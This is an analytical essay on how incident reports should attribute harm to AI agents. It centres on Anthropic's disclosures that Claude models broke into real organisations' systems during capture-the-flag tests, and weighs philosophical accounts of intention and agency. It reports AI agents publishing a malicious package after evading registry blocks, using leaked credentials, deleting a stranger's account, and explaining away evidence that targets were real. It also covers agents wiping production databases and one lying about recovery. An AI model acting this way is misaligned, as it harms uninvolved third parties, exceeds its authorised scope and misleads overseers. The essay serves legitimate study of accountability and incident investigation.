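# Attributing harm to AI agents in incident reports: deliberate acts or statistical events

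## Two ways to report harm caused by an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task over many steps, using tools that change things outside it. The model writes text that includes tool calls, which are commands that ordinary software carries out, such as running a program, fetching a web page or sending an email. The model then reads the result the software returns, and the cycle repeats. Between calls, most current models also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, which may leave out some of what drives the action. The transcript is the full record of instructions, reasoning, calls and results. A long task can involve a couple of thousand calls without human intervention.

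An incident is an occurrence in which an AI system's behaviour leads to harm, and a near miss is one in which it could foreseeably have done so. Reports on such events can follow either of two older models. They can describe causes and conditions, as an engineer's report on a burst pipe does, or what a person knew and which rule they broke, as a disciplinary report on an employee does. Both models can seem to fit an AI agent, because its transcript contains pages of what looks like deliberation and is also the output of a statistical process that might come out differently on a second run.

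Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported one set of events in both ways. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The company judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls; alignment is the fit between a model's behaviour and what its developers and users want from it.) On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and called the behaviour misaligned in two respects: biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence selectively in ways that favoured carrying on, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow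 pursuit of a task. Anthropic also retracted part of its July report, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

The known facts of the first three break-ins had barely moved in those six weeks.

### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of hacking skill. The model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve a secret piece of information, the flag. Anthropic ran the models without the cyber safeguards that ship with its released products, as is usual when measuring what a model can do. An outside firm, Irregular, built all four evaluations, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. Every prompt included a statement that the model had no internet access,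 and none specified which systems were in scope. In every case a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible, which Anthropic attributed in July to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

There were seven runs in all, each lasting between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work.

In one run, Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the fictional company's files telling staff to install a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Anyone who published a package under that name could expect the target's machines to run it. Mythos 5 spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account. It tried many email providers, searched for a phone number to register with and for cryptocurrency to pay for one, and eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. The malicious package it published stayed up for less than an hour,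 during which 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors who scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database.

Four runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, all on the same exercise. The model failed to get the flag from its intended target, searched more widely, and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded all users' email addresses, pulled chat histories, and deleted an account. The model described the site as real in its reasoning.

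An internal research model lost access to its target when the test environment shut the machine down on a 24-hour timer. The model searched for the machine, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, in a batch of transcripts it had missed in its first review. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness, and seven further attempts to give up also failed. Between these attempts, the model got into a third party's machine, used a password it found there to gain administrator access, harvested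 more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case that is often confused with these. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, so the misconfiguration common to the other four cases played no part.

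### The act reading and the event reading

An event reading describes the outcome as something that happened, with causes, conditions and a probability, and does not attribute aims or fault to the agent. An act reading describes the same outcome as something the agent did, explains it by the agent's aims and beliefs, and judges it against norms. A norm is any standard that conduct can meet or breach, such as an instruction, a permission, a law or a common expectation.

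Suppose the report form for the PyPI upload has a field headed "cause". On the event reading, the entry might be: *test environment open to the internet; prompt stated the opposite and set no scope; no live monitoring.* On the act reading, it might be: *the model published malware on a public registry in order to win the exercise, after explaining away signs that the registry was real.* Both entries fit the transcript. The first lists problems an engineer can fix, while the second describes the behavior of a model that will soon be used elsewhere.

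The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a real entry of the first sort, from a public incident monitor. It is machine-written and carries no official endorsement, and it attributes the access to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". Jake Moore, an adviser at the security firm ESET, went further in ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*. He called the July incidents a "clear design fault", arguing that models reach the outside world only if humans have given them the access or the tools.

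Both of Anthropic's own accounts mix the two ways of reporting. The July verdict reads like a report of an event, but it relied on the claim that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. That belief works as an excuse, as it would for a person. If an actor fires a gun that she reasonably believes is loaded with blanks, attention shifts to whoever loaded it. When Anthropic lost confidence that Claude had held this belief, the verdict that the failure was operational lost its main support, even though the misconfiguration had still happened. The September assessment still names the configuration error as the proximate cause, but adds the misaligned behaviour as a second failure which that error exposed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, had taken an intermediate position. It described a failure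 of operational security and two alignment issues, and left open what the models had worked out about their surroundings.

The choice of reading also changes which incident looks worst. In July Anthropic ranked the incidents by damage and put the Opus 4.7 runs first, because they had reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September it ranked them mainly by what the behaviour revealed about the model, and put Mythos 5 first. It was least worried about the early Opus 4.6, largely because that model had tried so often to quit, even though it had taken administrator control of a stranger's machine.

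### Four questions under one heading

Much of the disagreement between the two accounts comes from treating four separate questions as one: what caused the harm, whether the agent breached a norm, whether it intended or at least foresaw the harm, and who should be held accountable. The accounts differ most on intent and foresight, and less on the cause than their headlines suggest.

| Question | Anthropic, 30 July | Anthropic, 9 September |
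| --- | --- | --- |
| What caused the harm? | An environment open to the internet and a prompt stating the opposite | The same error, plus misaligned behaviour |
| Did the agent breach a norm? | Attacking was the task, though Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour | Yes, to varying degrees |
| Did it intend or foresee the harm? | Largely no: it took real systems for part of the exercise | Doubtful for Mythos 5; Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but assumed permission |
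| Who should answer? | Anthropic approaches the fixes as if the responsibility were its own alone | No finding on liability; Anthropic faults its own testing before release |

An incident report can name more than one cause, because two conditions can each be necessary for the same harm. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It can also be true that a model that stopped at the first good evidence of a real target would have done little or no damage. If a report form has room for only one cause, the writer has to choose, and usually picks one they are in a position to fix.

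A breach can also be established without establishing intent, as in the Mythos 5 run. Publishing malware on a registry used worldwide breaches a common expectation, and probably several laws, whatever the publisher believes about the registry. Anthropic said nearly as much in July, when it wrote that the lengths to which the model went fell short of ideal behaviour "regardless of what it believed about its environment". So the answer to the second question, about breach, is yes. The third, about intent, is much harder. Early in the run the model reasoned that on the real internet the upload would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's later experiments on the transcript gave reasons to doubt that this conclusion was entirely genuine, but no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. A report can record the breach, set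 out that evidence and leave the model's state of mind undecided.

Strictly, intending an outcome means acting to bring it about, as an end or as a means, rather than merely foreseeing it. When the model uploaded the package, its plan did not involve the vendor whose scanner installed it, and the model had no information that the company existed. Harm to the vendor was at most foreseeable at that point. The model later logged in to the vendor's database with leaked credentials on purpose, but its reasoning treated the target as part of the exercise. A single "yes" or "no" in an intent field would not record these differences.

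There is a general case for keeping the two questions apart. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action is not enough to establish misalignment, since the model may have had benign reasons, and that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour have largely found benign explanations. In the Claude incidents, however, the benign explanation came first, within a week of the discovery, and closer study weakened it. Anthropic has since said that its wish to disclose quickly limited the early analysis. That wish was a good reason to publish what had happened and what had been misconfigured, but the July report would have needed far less correction if it had left open the question of what the models believed.

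### What the reports are for

People write incident reports to prevent a repeat, to warn others and to hold someone to account, and these purposes favour different readings.

Treating harm as an event tends to be more useful for prevention. In July, Anthropic invoked a "blameless postmortem culture", an engineering custom of reviewing failures without blaming individuals, so that staff speak freely and the review finds weaknesses that could lead anyone to make the same mistake. Several of the fixes it announced on 31 August don't depend on what the agent believed or intended. Evaluators should check the isolation of the environment before every evaluation, confirm that the challenge is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. Phrasing limits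 this way would also help whoever writes the next report, because a model that exceeded a limit would have disobeyed an instruction, whereas the Claude models had only acted contrary to a description.

A warning also has to be useful to other companies. Another company running the same model has a different environment, so learning that Irregular's was misconfigured is of limited use to it. It needs to know whether the model tends to explain away evidence when a task is going badly, which is the kind of finding investigators look for when they treat an incident as an act. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, has proposed that investigators ask what "motives" drove a misbehaviour and how those motives arose from training and deployment conditions, according to The Decoder. The first question treats the misbehaviour as an act, while the second treats the motive itself as an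 event with causes. A report that identifies the wrong motive can mislead everyone who relies on the warning, and so can one that wrongly excuses the model. Fortune (2026) relayed Anthropic's conclusion that the failure was operational the day after Anthropic published it, nearly six weeks before the company changed its mind.

Accountability requires a breach, often a state of mind, and always somebody who can answer for the harm. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that once a hacked organisation files a criminal complaint, prosecutors must investigate and, if an offence is plausible, indict. But an incident report can describe a reckless model or a misconfigured environment without identifying anyone they could charge.

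Which finding gets reported depends partly on who writes the report. An operational failure is the more comfortable finding for a company that sells the model, since engineers can reconfigure a test environment in days, while a bad disposition remains wherever the model is used. Anthropic published the less comfortable finding anyway, but nobody could have compelled it to. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that reporting such incidents is still voluntary in the United States. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, the agency that investigates plane crashes. Their proposed investigator could compel documents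 and testimony and would have a duty to tell the public what happened. For the four Claude incidents, the nearest thing to an outside investigator is METR, which has an agreement with Anthropic for an initial eight weeks of access to transcripts and staff. On 23 November, METR's list of publications did not yet include a report on the incidents.

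## When a system's behaviour counts as something it did

In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the flag was the name of one user of the fictional company's chat application. Roughly 1,900 actions in, the model had moved on to the real company's application, where it deleted a user's account. A report could say that the model deleted the account, that it was looking for the flag, or that a stranger lost an account because a test environment was open to the internet. Philosophers were arguing over such choices well before language models existed, and which description an investigator can use depends on which philosophical answer they accept.

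### One event, several descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. Somebody else has poisoned the source. The man is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people inside, and Anscombe counts this as one action with four descriptions. She argued that an action is intentional under a description when the question "Why are you doing that?", understood as asking for a reason, applies to it. The question does not apply if the man can truthfully answer that he was not aware he was doing it. So if he does not know about the poison, his action can be intentional under the description "filling the tank" but not under "poisoning the household".

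In "Agency" (1971), Donald Davidson proposed that an event is a person's action if they did it intentionally under at least one description. If someone deliberately empties a cup of coffee, thinking it holds tea, spilling the coffee is their action even though they did not mean to spill coffee, because they meant to empty the cup. If the coffee spills because someone else jogs their elbow, the spill is not their action.

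The deletion resembles the emptied cup. If Opus 4.7 has intentions at all, it intentionally sent the request that removed the account, in a session devoted to finding the flag. On Davidson's test, the loss of a stranger's account was therefore something the model did, whatever it believed the account to be. The continuation of the early Opus 4.6 session is more like the jogged elbow. It was not the model's action, because the harness fault blocked its attempt to quit. The break-ins that followed were its actions, again assuming it has intentions.

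A sentence with a plain verb such as "deleted" stays true when its object is given another accurate description. If the model deleted the account, and the account belonged to a real person, then the model deleted a real person's account, whether or not it knew. This does not hold for phrases such as "in order to", "knowingly" and "tried to". "The model tried to delete a real person's account" could be false even if the model did delete one, so each such phrase needs its own evidence. There is little such evidence in this case. Anthropic does not explain what the deletion was for, and under later questioning the model said only that its request had likely removed a real record.

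None of this shows that a language model has intentions. Anscombe's question is a poor test, since a model trained to produce plausible text will offer a reason for almost anything. Davidson set a stricter condition in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He held that a reason pairs a desire, or some other favourable attitude, with a belief, and that the pair must cause the action. He later found that this condition was not enough. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a second man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His desire and belief caused the fall, yet he did not drop the man intentionally. The desire and belief must cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

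Investigators can re-run an AI agent from a point in its transcript with one piece of evidence changed, a technique called resampling. This is similar to returning a person to the same situation with a single belief removed, which nobody can do.

### What successful prediction shows

Daniel Dennett tied the question of which systems have beliefs to how we predict their behaviour. An observer taking the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its material make-up and the laws of nature. An observer taking the design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended, as people do with an alarm clock. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Dennett's example of a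 chess program, whose next move is easier to predict by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen than by tracing its code. Dennett held that predicting a system successfully in this way is enough to justify saying that it has beliefs.

Dennett's readers disagree about how much the intentional stance implies about a system. Dennett wrote that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the stance is by definition an intentional system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the stance as a tool that implies nothing about what the system really is, and warns against taking intentional-like behaviour as evidence of intentionality. The philosopher Christian List prefers a realist version in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He argues that predictive and explanatory success is evidence of real beliefs and goals, much as a driving licence is evidence that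 someone can drive but is not the ability itself. List's version is the most useful to investigators because it makes "the model believed it had permission" a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

List also gives a test for whether such states control behaviour. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. Anthropic came close to running this test on Opus 4.7. With the transcript unchanged, the model acted against the real company's system in about 69% of re-runs. The figure was 67% when researchers inserted a domain registration record showing that the business was years old. It fell to 23% when they inserted a banner stating that access was not permitted, and nearly all of those cases involved reading data rather than altering it. It fell to zero when they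 inserted a note from the operator prohibiting access.

Further proof that the company was real made no difference, while signs that the attack was unauthorised made a large one. An agent that already believed the company was real and assumed it had permission would be expected to behave this way. The result is not conclusive, because the researchers could change the text in the context but could not directly change a belief. A system that simply complied with the latest sentence about access would show the same drop.

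In one test of Mythos 5, ascribing beliefs to the model predicts its behaviour rather badly. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but stopped in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. An agent that has learned a rule and still has it in view should not behave so differently three steps later. How recently the instruction appeared explains the result better than anything the model might have believed about its scope, and Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) defends ascribing beliefs on pragmatic grounds, but finds this generally harder with language models than with people or animals, because a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and because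 models readily treat a description of a situation as a prompt to role-play.

Even if ascribing beliefs to a system predicted its behaviour perfectly, that would not justify blaming it. A chess program that "wants" the queen is not greedy, and nobody blames it for capturing her. A defender of Dennett can accept this, because his criterion was meant to sort systems by what explains them, and a company can warn others about what a model will probably do next without finding it at fault. But accepting this also undercuts Anthropic's July verdict, which excused Claude because of what it supposedly believed, since predictive success that is too weak to establish fault is also too weak to rule it out.

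### Resentment or management

P. F. Strawson began his account of blame with how people feel when someone injures them. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) he argued that holding people responsible is bound up with attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which respond to the goodwill or ill will that others show. He called these participant attitudes, because they belong to ordinary dealings between people, and contrasted them with the objective attitude, in which one person sees another as something to manage, treat, train or guard against.

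Strawson distinguished two kinds of excuse. "She didn't know" and "he was pushed" show that an injury carried no ill will, but leave the person open to resentment on other occasions. "He's only a child" exempts the person from resentment altogether, at least for now. The July plea of false belief was an excuse of the first kind, which makes sense only for something that could have shown ill will if it had known better. Yet nobody at Anthropic proposed resenting a model that had known better. The fixes the company announced then and later (more training, live monitors, sealed environments) were what Strawson would call treatment and management.

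The objective attitude is the right one for an incident report on a model, because none of the remedies depends on what the model deserves. A report that takes this attitude can still use words like "believed" and "wanted", just as a psychiatrist who manages a patient still has to know what the patient believes. It can therefore keep most of the act reading by explaining the model's behaviour by its apparent aims and measuring that behaviour against a rule, while leaving out the reproach.

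Some of these systems, however, respond when people reason with them, and an investigator who looks only for ways to adjust the system may miss that. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. This looks like a response to reasons, but a model that tends to give way to pointed questions would do the same. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and until some evidence does, there is no firm basis for resentment towards the model.

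However, we shouldn't extend the objective attitude from the model to the people around it. Whoever told the models there was no internet access, or left the connection open, can explain themselves, apologise and do better. Strawson's participant attitudes are therefore appropriate towards them, even where a company has good reasons to keep its reviews blameless.

### Wrongdoing without a mind

Moral philosophy has long distinguished moral evil, such as war or torture, which comes from human agency, from natural evil, such as earthquakes and famine, which does not. In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders argue that autonomous software produces harms that fit neither category well. Their later paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), supplies a theory for the new category, artificial evil.

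The theory depends on levels of abstraction, which are the sets of observable features someone chooses for describing a system. At a given level, a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if it can do good or harm. The observer sets a threshold on the observable features, and the agent does wrong when its actions cross that threshold. The agent doesn't need a mind, feelings or free will. Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, so an artificial agent can be the accountable source of a wrong, and appropriately censured, without being responsible for it. Censure here means repairing, disconnecting or deleting the agent, which is close to Strawson's objective attitude but adds a moral verdict.

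This approach is appealing to an investigator because it doesn't require settling what the model believed. For the deleted account, the observable features are the tool calls and their effects, and the threshold might be "does not destroy a third party's data". The log shows that Opus 4.7 crossed that threshold.

In 2006 Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems*, objected to the step of describing the machine on its own. She took five conditions from the standard philosophical account of action:

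- the agent has internal mental states, including an intending to act;
- something outward and bodily happens;
- the internal states cause it;
- it has an effect in the world;
- the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson argued that computers plausibly meet the last four conditions for moral agency but have no mental states. Even if someone construed them as having some, they would lack intentions to act that arise from freedom. She considered any level of abstraction that separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it irrelevant to whether the machine is a moral agent. Computers, unlike rocks, are made on purpose, so she called them moral entities rather than morally neutral objects. She wanted any evaluation to cover the designer, the artefact and the user together.

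Floridi and Sanders can reply that calling the agent an accountable source does not reduce its designers' obligations, because accountability is separate from responsibility. This is logically right but less reassuring in practice. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the phrase "autonomous behaviour" tends to end an inquiry because it sounds like an explanation but identifies nobody. Engineers call a system "autonomous" if it runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant use the word for a being that gives itself moral law. Medsker and Virmani consider it a category mistake to move from one meaning to the other. They want any incident report that attributes harm to autonomous behaviour to specify the human decisions that set the system's permissions.

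That is a good rule, and a report can follow it without taking a side on moral agency, but Medsker and Virmani's own cases suggest it isn't enough. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect, deleted and rebuilt a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed this to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon thus named a human decision but left out the agent's choice to delete everything. Medsker and Virmani also find mental vocabulary hard to avoid. A coding agent on the Replit platform wiped a database and then wrongly told its user that recovery was impossible, and they write that "it lied". Lying requires knowing the truth, so the word credits the system with more than the merely operational autonomy it is supposed to have.

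Johnson's argument is weakest on freedom. List answers that freedom depends on whether an agent can choose between alternatives and control what it does, and that we have to look for these abilities at the level where choices appear. A judge can find that a defendant acted freely without finding that the defendant broke the laws of physics. By the same reasoning, running on deterministic hardware doesn't settle whether a model acts freely. Nobody at Anthropic or its contractor intended an attack on a real company, so the purposes people built into the system don't explain the choice of target, a difficulty Johnson could not have met in the software of 2006. Johnson could reply that people are responsible for what they release even when it surprises them. That may be true, but it doesn't help the next company learn what the model is inclined to do.

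### The argument from companies

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) approaches machine agency through the company, an example the law already accepts. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks it would have been reasonable to hold the company itself responsible, which presupposes that a company can be an agent.

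His argument for that has two premises. The first is that we can't explain what certain organisations do without treating them as goal-directed agents, as economists find with firms and students of international relations find with states. The second is that if we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we are provisionally justified in thinking it really has that property, which is also why we believe in gravity. He concludes that firms really are agents. The argument doesn't require an agent to consist of people, so it also applies to any AI system whose behaviour nobody can explain in another way.

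Agency alone doesn't make something fit to bear responsibility. The fact that no human is responsible for a hurricane's damage is no reason to blame the hurricane. Having simple goals, as an animal does, wouldn't be enough either. List requires three further capacities: to judge what is permissible and respond to that judgement, to get the information needed to make it, and to control the choice. He calls entities with these capacities "conversable", a term from the philosopher Philip Pettit, meaning that others can challenge them with reasons and get reasons in return, which isn't possible with a storm or an animal.

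In 2021 List was careful not to claim that any AI system had reached that point. The Claude transcripts make the question less hypothetical. The early "NOT okay" from Mythos 5 is plainly a normative judgement, or the text of one, but the model then failed to act on it. People with good consciences do the same, and a single failure doesn't show that a capacity is missing. The momentum effect is stronger evidence against the model's standing as an agent, because a reason that loses much of its force after three turns is working more like a causal push than a reason.

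Some critics object that a company can weigh reasons because its members can, whereas a model has no members. List fairly replies that different mechanisms can produce the same capacity, but someone still has to show that a given model has such a mechanism. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, challenges the starting point of the argument by contrasting group agency with an evolutionary account, drawn from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. If that account were enough to explain what organisations do, companies would no longer be a precedent for AI agency. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects to List's policy conclusion that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if those systems are moral agents or someone else takes on their liability. It considers a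 requirement for "moral" AI too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking quality.

For an incident report, the indispensability premise matters most, and it has to be established case by case. The assumption of permission helps explain what Opus 4.7 did, whereas part of the best explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour is where text appeared in a long context.

### Sceptics about mental vocabulary

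Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in "Role play with large language models" (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing characters. Words such as "believes" and "wants" fit the character, while the underlying model could as easily play a different one. On this view, a transcript full of a hacker's reasoning shows the model playing a hacker. They acknowledged, however, that a user who has sent real money to a real bank account gains little from learning that the agent responsible was only playing a role.

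The fullest statement of the sceptical case is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. It compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers took this for an invented phrase. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted every sign his own chimpanzee, Nim, made, and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs about wanting an orange, had no grammar and was consistent with him signing more or less at random until the food came.

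Summerfield and colleagues found the same faults in the scheming literature: reliance on anecdote, missing control conditions, weak theory and exaggerated interpretation. They accept that it can be reasonable to treat behaviour as flowing from something like human intentional states, but they want researchers to support such descriptions by reporting how often the behaviour occurs, comparing conditions in a way that could rule out simpler explanations (the model followed its instructions, or made a mistake), and saying in advance what would count as evidence. By their criterion, an agent deceives only if it misleads another with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth, and they advise caution with the word "deception" where no experiment has established both. They also use the comparison with an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't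 show what he wants or how he will behave off the stage.

They anticipated several objections. They accepted that apparent scheming in a model's chain of thought is suggestive, but answered that such text may capture only part of what determines the output. They rejected the argument that the stakes justify a low bar for evidence, answering that letting fear of an outcome set the standard of proof invites groupthink, and that discredited work harms the whole field. They compared a single striking episode to a tennis player calling a good serve out, where an observer can't tell from one call whether the player cheated or misjudged the ball.

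Only part of this critique carries over to the Claude incidents. Summerfield and colleagues were writing about invented scenarios that nudged models towards blackmail or sabotage, whereas nobody wrote these exercises to provoke an attack on a real company. Anthropic's September experiments also have the control conditions that much of the earlier work lacked. But the exercises did tell the models to break into something, so following instructions explains much of what happened. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 on simulated tasks in ordinary software engineering, data work and system operations, with no hacker role, and it still tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60% of runs. Those tasks were staged too, but the behaviour evidently didn't depend on the model playing a hacker.

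Nobody can yet say that Mythos 5 met the criterion for deception when it called the internet a simulation. The analyses of its internal activity hint at unspoken doubt, but Anthropic regards them as inconclusive on their own. Summerfield and colleagues worried about researchers who over-interpret evidence as a sign of rogue behaviour. Their caution should apply equally to charitable interpretations, and the July report ignored it by reading innocence into the kind of evidence they distrust.

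The argument continued through 2026, though most of the people making it did not respond to one another. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that attributing a mind is something the reader does, and that the fluency of language models sustains the habit long after it has stopped being merely convenient. This may well be right about emotions, the paper's main concern. It works less well for beliefs about a task, because the rate at which Opus 4.7 attacked depended on the information about authorisation in its context, and that is a fact about the model regardless of who reads the transcript. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) had already given the philosophical case for ascribing such beliefs. On a functionalist view, a belief is whatever state plays the role of a belief, and language agents store and use English sentences that their designers meant to play that role. Anthropic reported in September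 that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### What each position would let a report say

The table returns to the deleted account, and sets out what an investigator could write on each view with the evidence now public.

| Position | The report could say | The report could not yet say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anscombe and Davidson | The model deleted a user's account while looking for the flag | It meant to delete a real person's account |
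| Dennett | It behaved as an agent would that wanted the flag and assumed it had permission | It was at fault |
| Strawson, objective attitude | It needs further training, closer monitoring or narrower permissions | It deserves resentment, or forgiveness |
| Floridi and Sanders | It was the accountable source of a wrong: it destroyed a third party's data | It bears responsibility |
| Johnson | People designed, configured and ran a system that deleted a stranger's account | The model was a moral agent |
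| List | It probably did assume permission, and that assumption made a difference to what it did | It is fit to bear responsibility |
| Shanahan | It played a hacker who took the site to be fair game | The model itself held the hacker's beliefs |
| Summerfield and colleagues | It acted against the site in 69% of re-runs, and in 23% with a no-access banner | It knew that it had no permission |

All eight could accept the statement that a request from the model deleted a user's account, but they disagree about the word "assumed". An investigator who wants to avoid that disagreement can write that the model acted as though it had permission, mostly held back when a banner said it didn't, and stopped altogether when the operator said so. That gives another company what it needs to predict the model's behaviour without committing anyone to a view about minds.

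## Identifying the rule that was broken

A reporter who records the account deletion as a breach has to identify the rule it broke, which the transcript doesn't make clear. Nobody had told Opus 4.7 to leave the real company alone, and none of the prompts in the four Claude incidents listed which systems were in scope.

Norms for an agent's task come from several places. The people running the agent give explicit instructions, and the task implies limits that nobody spells out. The owner of each system the agent reaches decides who may use it, and the law applies throughout. A single tool call can breach one of these norms and comply with the rest, so a finding must specify which norm the agent broke.

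### Instructions, access rules and laws

Explicit instructions are the easiest rules to check because they are in the transcript, but a reporter who compares the action only with their literal wording may clear a model that exploited a loophole. When Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for biased reasoning, about 13% of the episodes it flagged involved the model deciding that a shortcut was acceptable because it was within the letter of the rules. In a later test, a model got round an explicit prohibition by reasoning that publishing a package to a registry isn't really attacking the registry.

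Technical permissions are a poor guide too. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at PocketOS, a software company serving automotive businesses, that ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the entire production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm. That permission made the deletion possible, but it is hard to believe that anyone meant it to cover wiping the production database. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that an agent can have permission to inspect code without permission to contact the project's maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute relied on this distinction in its July tests. Its testers had deliberately enabled internet access but still counted 19 actions,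 in 10 of 122 runs, as unauthorised. Anthropic accepted the term "unauthorised" for Mythos 5's part in them.

An operator cannot waive a third party's rule by leaving scope unstated, so nothing in Anthropic's prompt could give Opus 4.7 permission to enter another company's systems. However, the company's own rule may be hard to find. In the July incidents, the models got in partly through weak passwords and partly through addresses that required no login. Even a weak password shows that access is restricted, which an open address does not, but few people would take the lack of a login as permission to delete a customer's account.

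The law on access does not always match an operator's rules. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the main US hacking statute, even though his department forbade the purpose. By the same reasoning, an agent that misuses access it properly holds may breach its operator's policy without breaching that statute. Opus 4.7's case is simpler because it had no authorised access to the real company. But hacking statutes apply to people and usually require a state of mind, so a report can say at most that the conduct would probably be unlawful if a person had done it knowingly.

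### Limits that nobody wrote down

The obvious objection to saying that the Opus 4.7 runs broke the operator's rules is that there was no such rule. Anthropic came close to saying this in July, when it wrote that Claude had done what these exercises train human experts to do, and that the model would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The objection is partly fair, because if an agent had no way of discovering a limit, crossing it is better evidence about the person who wrote the prompt than about the agent.

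Instructions always carry limits that the people giving them never thought to state. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that someone asks him to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. "I didn't mean that sort of game" is a fair complaint, even if the person never thought of gambling when making the request. Under a test from a 1939 judgment by Lord Justice MacKinnon, English contract law implies a term if both parties would have said "Oh, of course!" to a bystander who suggested writing it down. If a bystander had asked Anthropic beforehand whether the model should stay out of real companies that happened to have the right name, Anthropic would undoubtedly have said yes.

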